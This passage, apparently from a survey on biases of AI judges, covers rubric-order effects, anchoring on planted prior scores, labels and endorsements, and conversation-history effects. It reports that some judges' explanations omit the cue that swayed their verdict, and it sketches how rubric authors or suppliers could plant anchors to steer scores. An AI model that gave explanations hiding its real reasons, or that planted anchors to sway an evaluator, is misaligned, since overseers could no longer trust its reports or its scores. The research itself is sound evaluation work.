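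Raising the temperature did not change the bias, and telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. For GPT-OSS-20B on HANNA, the bias fell as reasoning increased to the medium setting, then rose slightly. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list increased the spread of the slot bonus by 21%, while adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, cut it by about a third. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options, and for Gemma-3-27B it roughly doubled between five and nine. Most judges also did badly with two options, but those lists used two descriptions taken from a longer scale, so the result may not apply to yes-or-no criteria.

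### The order of the criteria

Many prompts ask for scores on several criteria at once, so the criteria have an order too. When Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria and kept each scale fixed, the score depended on the criterion's position in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the material. The largest single gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. The same model's engagement scores for stories were 0.52 points above their usual level when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores hardly change with the order of the score options, still had gaps of up to 0.54 points.

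A likely cause is that the judge writes its scores one after another and can draw on the earlier ones. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate the coherence of a summary and then its factual consistency in the same output. The two scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement with experts on coherence, measured by Kendall's tau (a rank correlation), fell from 0.400 when it scored coherence first to 0.368 when it scored it last. This drop is modest, and the near-perfect correlation is much stronger evidence that the judge doesn't score the criteria independently.

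Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes the order of the criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software package for rubric scoring, does this by default. But other systems, including the training setup in *Rubric Dropout*, score the whole rubric in one call.

A judge that is sensitive to the order of criteria may still miss changes in their meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is unrelated to the MT-Bench paper of 2023, used a small model to reverse the meaning of criteria for medical conversations. The verdict should have reversed each time, but it did so in only 16.8% of the pairs with responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those with responses from LLaMA. Faulty rewrites may explain some of the failures, but a manual check of the pairs makes it unlikely that they explain most of them.

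### Different winners with similar correlations

Developers often use rubric scores to choose the best of several answers. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidates per prompt, once by the average score over the ten rotations and once by the average of ten judgments with the scores always listed from 1 to 5. The top candidate differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. GPT-OSS-120B's slot preferences nearly cancel out over thousands of items, but order can still push individual scores up or down, and its top candidate differed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

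These percentages probably overstate how often a clear winner loses. At temperature 0, ten judgments in the same order are nearly identical, so the conventional list gives mostly whole-number scores, and four candidates on a five-point scale will often tie. Averages over ten different orders tie less often, so some of the changes must be ties that the extra orders broke. A candidate that needs to come first still gains as much from a tie broken in its favor as from a reversal.

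The change of winner may barely lower the judge's correlation with human scores over a whole dataset, which is the usual check. Suppose people give the two answers to an easy question 4.4 and 4.2, and the two answers to a hard question 2.1 and 1.9. A judge that gives the same scores has a correlation of 1 with the human ratings. If a different rubric order makes the judge swap the scores within each pair, both winners change, but the correlation only falls to 0.985. It stays high because nearly all the variation in scores is between the questions, and the judge still scores the answers to the easy question about two points higher than the answers to the hard one.

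Real data show the same pattern. For Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval, averaging over rotations changed the correlation with human scores by only 0.011, which is within the margin of error, but it changed the top candidate on 26% of prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but 0.27 within a prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved, and about two thirds of the pairs had tied scores. The paper did not vary the rubric order, but its results explain why a small order effect can change the winner, because the judge only weakly distinguishes between answers to the same prompt and often gives them equal scores.

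### How many orders are enough

Averaging over rotations removes the slot preference by construction, and it often improves agreement with human ratings too. Xu and colleagues compared ten rotations with ten judgments in the conventional order, for six judges on two datasets. The rotations gave a significantly higher correlation with human ratings in eight of the twelve cases and a significantly lower one in none. The gains were generally largest for judges with a clear bias, such as GPT-OSS-20B, whose correlation rose by about 0.08 on both datasets. GPT-OSS-120B gained about 0.02. However, Gemma-3-12B, which has the second-strongest slot preference of the six, gained nothing on HANNA.

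Ten random orders worked about as well as ten rotations, so the orders did not need to be exactly balanced. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Repeating the conventional order ten times gave only 8%.

Shuffling the options once per item takes less compute, but each result still depends on the order the options happened to get, as it does when candidates are shuffled. When Rao and Callison-Burch turned off this shuffling in *Autorubric*, accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, and rose by 4.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. They ran each setting once, and LLaMA's agreement with the reference labels was no better than chance, so its gain means little.

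### Score labels and graded reference answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) were using a judge to score a financial advice assistant when they found that adding one example of a 4-point response to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated responses. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they tested five judges on four benchmarks and varied the order of the score descriptions, the labels on the scores, and the presence of a reference answer with a score attached. The table gives the share of scores that changed for two of the judges on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses, compared with a prompt that lists the scores from 1 to 5 and has no reference answer.

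| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Scores listed in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letter grades instead of numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit random variation, but they don't report how many scores change when the prompt stays the same, so part of each percentage may be noise. A changed score is also not always worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.584 with the reversed list and to 0.595 with the random one, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.509 to 0.483 with the random list. Li's team advises against random order because it lowered accuracy for most judges. This doesn't conflict with the benefit that Xu and colleagues found. They averaged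 several random orders, whereas Li's team used one judgment per response.

The reference answers produced the clearest anchor. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote answers to fit each score from 1 to 4 and checked each other's work. When the prompt contained one of these answers, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the response they were judging a similar score. Because the quality of each reference matched its label, the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the text. References with full marks changed many scores but gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human raters, presumably because they show the judge what a good answer contains. An evaluator who includes a reference answer therefore does better with an excellent one than with a mediocre one.

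The numbers on a scale still affect how recent models rate texts. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. They changed one feature at a time: the number of points, whether the model could use decimals, or whether the scale included negative numbers. One such change moved about 20% of texts to a different category (low, middle or high). Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive, especially to negative numbers. The low end of a scale from −5 to +5 suggests an opposite of toxicity, while the low end of a scale from 0 to 10 suggests only its absence. Detailed rubrics did not reduce the effect.

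### Who can exploit the rubric

Whoever writes or chooses the rubric has far more opportunity to exploit its order than a candidate, who normally can't change it. Absolute scores are the easiest to manipulate. The conventional order lists the highest score last, and a developer who grades a product with Gemma-3-27B can expect a better result from that order than from its reverse. With GPT-OSS-20B, the reverse order should help. Rankings are harder to manipulate because every candidate is graded with the same list, although the order affects an answer on the border between two scores more than one that clearly fits a description.

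The order of criteria could favour a particular candidate. If later scores shift towards earlier ones, a rubric that starts with one candidate's strongest criterion should raise that candidate's remaining scores more than its rivals'. This follows from the results of Stureborg and colleagues, but none of these experiments tested it as a form of manipulation.

Reordering is also harder to notice than the rubric edits by Ding and colleagues, which changed the wording. A reviewer checking the criteria for fairness will find the same criteria in any order. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) convert a rubric into a fixed checklist and store a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checklist. The hash would expose a later reordering, but not an order that the rubric's author had already chosen for its effect.

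A candidate has the same opportunity if it helps write the rubric, for instance when a supplier proposes the acceptance criteria for its own work. Xu and colleagues point to a similar risk in surveys, where whoever writes the questionnaire could order the options to steer the answers of respondents who let a language model reply for them.

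## Scores, labels and endorsements shown before the judgment

An evaluator who shuffles the candidates and uses a fixed rubric can still influence a judge by showing it the score of a previous draft, another model's label, or a note that most readers liked the text.

### A low score from an earlier attempt

Kapetanovic and colleagues used 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer per task, with instructions to be "competent but not exceptional". Eight judges scored these answers under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added a statement that the answer was a revision. The third added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score. The prompt presented this score as genuine, but it was drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. It was always below the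 acceptance threshold of 4.0 because accepted work would not return for another round. Of the 192,000 calls to the judges, 185,271 returned a usable score.

The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in score (0 to 5) | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
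| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B's change in score is indistinguishable from zero, and so are the changes in acceptance for the two larger Llama models. The judgments of the two strongest commercial models in the test shifted the most, so more capable judges are not necessarily safer. Claude's change also varied a lot between tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its average runs from −1.14 to −0.25. Across all the judges, scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds of task. Temperature made little difference.

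Answers that already score high have more room to fall than to rise, which could produce a drop like this without any anchoring. To check this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked only at the 60 cases where the average score without metadata was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. The score still fell in 50 of them, and the average change was −0.23.

The experiment used only low prior scores, so it can't show whether a high one would raise the verdict. It also had no condition with an irrelevant number in the same place, and the third condition added an attempt number as well as a score. The drop is therefore an effect of the metadata as a whole, and some of it may come from the information that the work has already failed at least once.

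### The presence of a score and its size

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. GPT-4.1's interface reports these probabilities, so Kapetanovic and colleagues could see how close the model came to giving a different score. They had it score one creative-writing text 100 times without metadata, 100 times with the revision note, and 100 times with each of four prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

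Without metadata, GPT-4.1 assigned a 92.6% probability to a score starting with 5 and 7.4% to one starting with 4. When it was shown a prior score, almost all of the probability shifted to a score starting with 4. The average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full metadata. A prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. If GPT-4.1 had been adjusting towards the prior score, 1.0 should have lowered its score more than 3.9 did.

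This pattern varies by model and by text. It was weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, and the metadata barely changed the verdicts of the two larger Llama models. Even GPT-4.1 behaved differently on another text, an answer to a summarization task, where each additional point in the prior score raised the verdict by 0.27 points on average. Someone who plants a low score to harm a rival's work may therefore succeed with any failing score, or may need a very low one, depending on the text.

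### Wrong labels in a compliance check

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels as anchors, using 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. A person had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting from the campaign's description, or prohibited. An earlier classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had been right on 219 and wrong on 222. GPT-4.1 then reclassified the samples.

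On the classifier's 222 errors, GPT-4.1 found the right label in 48 cases (21.6%) when it worked without metadata, but in only 25 (11.3%) when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. The revision note alone did not lower this rate (23.0%). GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the classifier in 65.8% of cases without seeing that label and in 81.5% after seeing it.

The researchers planted one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, on each of the 219 samples that the classifier had got right. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these samples correctly (76.3%). With the planted labels, it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.2%), and its accuracy fell to 68.5%.

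The lost corrections matter more for manipulation because they can help a sender who hasn't planted anything. If a first check wrongly passes a prohibited message, the sender benefits whenever the second check receives that label with the message.

### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to GPT-4.1's prompt. In one, they instructed the model to analyze each criterion separately before deciding. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The table shows the results for the summarization text and for the 219 samples with a planted wrong label.

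| Prompt | Summary score without and with metadata | Change in score per point of prior score | Compliance accuracy without and with a wrong label | Correct verdicts that moved to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 → 3.82 | +0.27 | 76.3% → 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Step by step | 4.46 → 3.83 | +0.51 | 68.0% → 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | −0.01 | 74.4% → 74.4% | 4.3% |

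The warning protected accuracy in the compliance task, but the summary score still dropped by 0.46 points. With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, but the presence of the metadata still lowered the score. This suggests that a grade can fall simply because the judge is shown that the work has a history of rejection. In a three-way classification, the verdicts don't run from low to high, so most of the harm has to come from the particular label shown, and the warning seems to suppress that label's influence. This explanation is an inference from the figures. The score test used only one text, so something peculiar to that text could also explain the difference.

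The warning did not fully remove the label's effect in the compliance task either. GPT-4.1, given the warning, corrected 29.7% of the classifier's 222 errors when it was not shown the label and 22.5% when it was.

Step-by-step reasoning made the summary score depend more on the prior score, and the total drop grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. In the compliance task, the results were too uncertain to show whether step-by-step reasoning changed the loss of accuracy compared with the ordinary prompt. Writing out its reasoning therefore does not protect a judge from an anchor in its prompt.

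### Favourable ratings and endorsements

A candidate would usually benefit from an anchor that raises its score. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested both high and low anchors on three models made for cheap automatic decisions: Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. These models return a choice or a score with probabilities and write no explanation. They judged 9,000 items for humour, helpfulness or summary quality. In some conditions, the prompt included a high or low rating attributed to earlier readers or to a previous automated judge. In a control condition, the prompt mentioned feedback without revealing what it was.

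The table shows how much higher the models scored a text with a favourable rating than the same text with an unfavourable one, as a percentage of the full scale.

| Task | Source of the rating | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Readers | 4.0 | 7.3 | 21.2 |
| Humour | Previous judge | 2.5 | 2.1 | 19.1 |
| Helpfulness | Readers | 16.5 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Helpfulness | Previous judge | 11.8 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
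| Relevance of summaries | Readers | 5.7 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Relevance of summaries | Previous judge | 5.2 | 0.8 | 10.3 |

All 18 differences are positive. Jev's 16.5% for helpfulness is about two thirds of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. These figures compare good ratings with bad ones, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from praise or from criticism. The control condition, which used unspecified feedback, gives a hint for Perplexity Decider's humour scores. Compared with that control, favourable reader ratings increased the average error by 4.8% of the scale, while unfavourable ones had little net effect on it.

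Endorsements also changed the outcome of direct comparisons. The prompt included a statement that 80% of previous readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, along with an instruction to judge only the texts. When Agrawal and Mamidi swapped the two percentages, Perplexity Decider picked a different text in 40.4% of the humour pairs, Jev in 22.0% and Clef Flash in 10.1%. When the same prompt was repeated, Perplexity Decider's choice changed in only 0.08% of pairs, so an evaluator who tested only for repeatability would have rated the most easily swayed model as the most reliable. Notes about a previous judge's choice had smaller effects in these comparisons, and the effect on Jev's choices between summaries was indistinguishable from zero.

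Author labels could sway a judge as much as endorsements. When Clef Flash compared summaries, swapping the labels "human" and "AI" changed its choice in 39.5% of pairs. When it judged helpfulness, the same labels had no clear effect on its probabilities.

The control conditions also show that metadata can affect a judgment even when it contains no information. A note that left the source of the summaries unspecified lowered Jev's probability for one of the two candidates by 4.7 percentage points on average. A similar effect could explain part of the drop that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured.

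These are specialized models, and Agrawal and Mamidi did not also test conventional LLM judges. However, several conventional judges shifted their scores towards those of the graded reference answers in rubric prompts, so favourable ratings probably affect them too. People who would benefit from a favourable judgment often have a chance to plant such ratings. For example, a supplier may fill in a field for previous ratings, and a shop may display its own approval figures to an agent that compares products.

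### The first review in a meta-review

Sometimes the model has to judge the earlier opinions themselves. At a scientific conference, a meta-review combines several reviewers' reports on a paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write meta-reviews for 50 papers and used a regression to estimate how much each reviewer's score influenced the decision. The first reviewer's score had a weight of 0.255 in GPT-4o's decisions and 0.193 in those of the human committees, so a point from the first reviewer counted about a third more with GPT-4o.

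This order effect works through an anchor, as in the multiplication task that Tversky and Kahneman gave to students. Chen and colleagues reduced the weight to 0.221 by adding the reviews one at a time and making the model resolve any conflict before it continued. This closed a little over half of the gap to the human figure.

The evidence is weaker than for prior scores. The weights are imprecise because they come from only fifty papers, and the reviews always appeared in the order of the dataset. Shuffling the same reviews would show whether the first one had more influence because of its position or because it happened to be more persuasive. If position matters, whoever arranges the reviews could help a paper by putting the most favourable one first.

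### What happens inside the model

Research on the internal causes of anchoring has mostly used questions with numerical answers. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) gave six small, older models questions based on the one about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and calculated the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 usually shifted probability towards higher answers. The expected answer typically rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original human experiment, though the two figures are not directly comparable.

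Valencia-Clavijo also measured the anchor's contribution by adding it to every combination of the prompt's other three parts and averaging the change in the answers' log-probabilities. This contribution did not always change in line with the model's estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, a higher anchor often produced a higher estimate but a smaller contribution. Measuring how strongly a part of the prompt affects the probabilities is therefore not enough to predict whether it will raise or lower the answer.

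Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, looked for the effect in the 32 layers through which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes text. They ran a prompt normally and saved the model's internal values, then ran a corrupted version of the prompt. In the corrupted run, they restored the saved values for one word at one layer and measured how far the original answer returned. On ten questions, restoring the values for words connected with the anchor helped bring back the original answer only before the middle layers. They concluded that anchoring is shallow and that other information can dilute it in the later stages of a longer reasoning process.

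A later study found that the location depends on the model. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, placed a sentence about the number on a slot machine before 100 estimation questions with nine answer options. The control prompts replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens. The experiment on prior scores lacked this kind of matched control. Low numbers lowered the estimates and high numbers raised them in all four models. The connections that carried the effect were concentrated in the earlier layers of the two Llama models, but in the middle and later layers of the two Qwen models.

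Low and high anchors seem to work through many of the same connections in the model. Owusu and colleagues selected the 5% of connections that mattered most for each direction and found that about two thirds were in both sets. The connections identified with low anchors also accounted for the effect of high anchors almost as well as those identified with high anchors. This makes it more plausible that a high prior score would raise a judge's verdict, just as a low one reduces it.

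However, an evaluator can't use a model's record on factual estimation questions to predict how it will behave as a judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed clear anchoring on 34.7% of the questions that Huang and colleagues asked, yet the prior scores didn't affect the Llama-3.1-8B judge in the grading experiment. Reasoning models did better on the same questions (25.0% for DeepSeek-R1), but DeepSeek-R1 still lowered its scores by 0.27 points as a judge.

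### Explanations that leave out the cue

A judge's written explanation would be a useful safeguard if it mentioned the anchor whenever the anchor influenced the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether this happens with six judges that compared pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of stories. Below each pair, the prompt included a claim about each text, for example that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. The researchers then swapped the claims and measured how much more often a text won when it had the favoured claim.

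Claude-3-Haiku chose a story 71 percentage points more often when the story had the recent date, but its explanations never mentioned the date. When GPT-4o chose between factual answers, the difference was 30 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. Qwen3-235B chose a story 74 points more often when the story's author was labeled "educated", but only 13% of its explanations referred to education.

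A model may also mention a label that had little effect on its choice. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping those labels changed its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who searches explanations for bias would therefore miss strong influences and flag some that have almost no effect.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether labels can change a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. Five small open models compared two paraphrases of one summary, so neither was meaningfully better. The labels either attributed one paraphrase to a language model and the other to an older summarization method, or gave them badges that looked credible but meant nothing. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation changed considerably. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a substantial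 share of the explanations used language that matched the label, and the meaningless badges produced about as much of this language as the other labels.

This fits the idea that a judge justifies its verdict with whatever the label suggests. The evidence is not strong, since Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and any change to a prompt can alter the wording of a reply. Their results for verdicts are more striking, with judges changing 76% to 85% of their verdicts when they first saw false labels and then learned the true ones. A procedure that made them record quotations as evidence before choosing a winner cut this to 5% to 22%. But it also led them to declare ties on more than 80% of unlabelled pairs, which left far fewer preferences to reverse.

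### When an earlier score is evidence

One could object that a judge should consider an earlier score. People usually take an earlier medical opinion or a colleague's reference into account, and the judges in these experiments could not have known that the scores were random or the endorsements invented.

Statistics gives a rule for how much attention is reasonable. Suppose a judge's own reading of a text is x, the earlier score is p, and both measure the same quality with independent errors that average zero. The best weighted average of the two is

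combined score = (1 − w) × x + w × p, where w = Vx / (Vx + Vp)

Vx and Vp are the variances of the two errors. If both scores are equally reliable, w is one half. If the earlier score has three times the error variance of the other, w is one quarter. If the earlier score carries no information, w should be zero.

GPT-4.1's scores for the summarization text come close to following this rule. Each additional point in the prior score raised the verdict by 0.27 points, so w = 0.27. The prior scores averaged 2.475 and GPT-4.1's own scores averaged 4.245, so the rule predicts an average verdict of 3.77, close to the actual average of 3.82. GPT-4.1 behaved as if the prior score were a real but less reliable measurement, which would have been sensible if the score had been one. The creative-writing text doesn't fit the rule, because a prior score of 1.0 had the same effect as one of 3.9.

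Under the same rule, an earlier score loses its value if it was given to a previous draft, because the author may have fixed the faults since. Two scores from the same model, or from models with similar training, probably share errors. If the errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, averaging the two scores reduces the variance by only 5%, compared with 50% for independent errors. In the compliance data, GPT-4.1 repeated about two thirds of the classifier's mistakes without having seen them, which suggests such overlap.

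Seeing a classifier's label can make a judge less independent without making it less accurate overall. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 samples (48.8%), about the same as the classifier (49.7%). In ordinary use, the classifier's label would be right about half the time, and correct labels might have corrected GPT-4.1 on some of the 52 samples that it got wrong and the classifier got right. The experiment supplied only wrong labels, so it can't show whether the real ones would have raised or lowered overall accuracy. But a company runs a second check to find the errors of the first, and GPT-4.1 found about half as many of the classifier's errors when it could see the label.

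Independence also matters when someone combines the verdicts later. Suppose a first judge gives a text 3.0 and a second judge, working alone, would give it 4.2. Their average is 3.6. If the second judge sees the 3.0 and moves halfway towards it, it reports 3.6, and the average drops to 3.3. The first judge's opinion now has three quarters of the weight, even though the two reported scores are weighted equally. To avoid this, an evaluator can get the second judge's score before showing it the first, then combine the two with a weight chosen in advance.

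Endorsements raise the same issue, because the opinion of 80% of readers, if real, would be excellent evidence of whether a joke is funny. But Agrawal and Mamidi instructed the models to judge only the text, so relying on the endorsements broke the instructions even if the inference was reasonable. The invented endorsements also reduced Perplexity Decider's agreement with human preferences on humour, by 4.6 percentage points when the first text always received the endorsement and by 6.0 when the second always did.

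A judge should give no weight to a score planted as an anchor, because whoever planted it wanted a particular result and would have chosen the same number regardless of the work's quality. A judge that sees only a field marked "prior score" can't tell a planted score from an honest one. The evaluator needs to know who could write to that field before deciding whether to show it to the judge.

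## Earlier examples and verdicts in the same conversation

A judge's prompt often contains material about items other than the one being assessed. An evaluator may include a few examples with verdicts to show the judge what deserves a pass. To save money, an evaluator may also send many items through one conversation, so earlier items and the judge's replies to them stay in the prompt. The earlier-verdict effect is the influence that verdicts already in the conversation can have on the next one.

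Earlier verdicts can shift the next one in two directions. In assimilation, the next verdict moves toward the earlier ones, so a run of rejections makes another rejection more likely. In contrast, it moves away from them, as when a mediocre essay gets a better mark because it comes after several poor ones. Placing five weak items before a candidate therefore hurts it under assimilation and helps it under contrast. People show both effects, and *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites one experiment in which assessors who began with poor search results rated later ones more generously, and another in which a highly rated first document raised the rating of the second.

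### Labelled examples in the judge's instructions

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) summarises early research on examples in prompts, which predates most LLM judges. Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that GPT-3 favoured the most common label among its examples (majority-label bias) and the labels of the last examples (recency bias). In 2022, Min and colleagues found that the mix of labels affected the output more than whether the labels were correct, and Lu and colleagues found that the order of the examples alone could change accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

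Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the mix of labels in a judge's worked examples also affects its verdicts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt with four examples and had it accept or reject answers to questions about videos by comparing each one with a reference answer. They used the same 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and changed only the examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
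|---|---|---|
| 1 "yes", 3 "no" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 "yes", 2 "no" (one set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 "yes", 2 "no" (another set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 "yes", 1 "no" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The examples with mostly "yes" verdicts strongly shifted the judge toward "yes", while those with mostly "no" verdicts had almost no effect. On NExT-QA, the judge with three "yes" examples wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. With three "no" examples, it wrongly accepted 33 and wrongly rejected 30.

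The evidence for this asymmetry is thin, because only one set of examples had a "yes" majority and it also contained a different mix of question types. A test with a single example gives partial support. On MSVD-QA, both "yes" examples led to more acceptances than either "no" example, but on NExT-QA one of the two "yes" examples led to slightly fewer acceptances than one of the "no" examples. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so "no" examples only offset this tendency. Their figures offer little support for this, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did.

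The result still matters to anyone who relies on a published pass rate. On the full NExT-QA test, the score was 82.2% with the "yes"-heavy set of examples and averaged 55.4% with the other three sets. A developer could choose such examples on purpose, but an evaluator could also choose them by accident, because evaluators tend to illustrate a task with good answers.

Earlier examples, like the order of a rubric, should affect a ranking less than a pass rate. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each of 1,753 prompts. The judge gave the best response the highest score on 71.7% of prompts without an example, 72.4% with a scored example of a good response to another prompt, and 73.8% with a scored example of a bad one. The margin of error for the first figure is about two points, so the difference between a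 good and a bad example may be chance. When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per response, the bad example made little difference (81.7% with it, 81.5% without).

### Threshold priming in search results

Many companies that build search engines now ask a language model to label a whole batch of passages at once for relevance to a query. Chen, Liu and colleagues used ten queries and passages that human assessors had rated from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full answer). They made two versions of each batch, one opening with passages rated 3 and the other with passages rated 0, and ended both with the same passages rated 2. The model scored the whole batch in one reply. The researchers call the resulting shift in the later passages' scores threshold priming, because the opening passages seem to set the threshold for the later ones.

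The table gives the models' scores for the final passages, averaged over the ten queries.

| Model | 4 opening and 4 final passages: after 3s | After 0s | 8 opening and 8 final passages: after 3s | After 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

Most of these results show contrast. In the long batches, GPT-4o rated the same passages 0.77 points higher after irrelevant passages than after excellent ones, on a scale whose ends are only three points apart. Llama-2-70B showed contrast in the short batches but slight assimilation in the long ones, so the direction of the effect can change with the number of items. It can also change with the subject. In the short batches, GPT-4o showed contrast on nine queries and assimilation on the tenth, which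 was about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation.

The experiment can't separate the influence of the opening passages from the influence of the scores the model had just given them. It also provides little evidence about current models. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, used 49 queries but again tested older models (GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3). The researchers tested whether telling the models to imitate various personalities reduced the effect. An agreeable personality reduced it in all eight test set-ups for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. The researchers measured only the size of the gap between the two batches, so their results don't show whether the effect was contrast or assimilation.

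### The AMEL experiment

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", tested newer models and controlled the earlier verdicts directly. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice, with 21 test items in each domain. The models judged every item in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The answers in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or balanced between the two. Temkit repeated each condition ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls after removing duplicates.

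Temkit wrote the histories in advance and gave each earlier item the correct verdict, so poor code received a "no" and good code a "yes". The verdicts looked like the models' own, but the models had not produced them. Unlike a planted prior score, these verdicts were about other items and gave no information about the item being judged.

The average shift was 5.4 percentage points, or 0.17 standard deviations. The most common answer over ten repetitions differed from the one in a fresh conversation in 15.3% of all combinations of model, item and history. It changed in 29.3% of combinations for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. Chance must explain some of these changes but is unlikely to explain most of them, because the models' answers in fresh conversations were 96.9% consistent on average.

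The effect was larger on items that the model had answered inconsistently in fresh conversations. Conversation history shifted its answers by 0.15 standard deviations when it had always given the same answer, and by 0.36 when its answers had been close to evenly split. The difference is larger in percentage points, at 4.1 against 13.5.

Larger models generally shifted less. The average shift was 12.0 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 12.9 for Llama-3.2-3B, but about 4 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Histories with mostly "no" answers changed the share of "yes" and "no" answers to the same item by an average of 16.9 points in either direction, compared with 11.1 points for histories with mostly "yes" answers.

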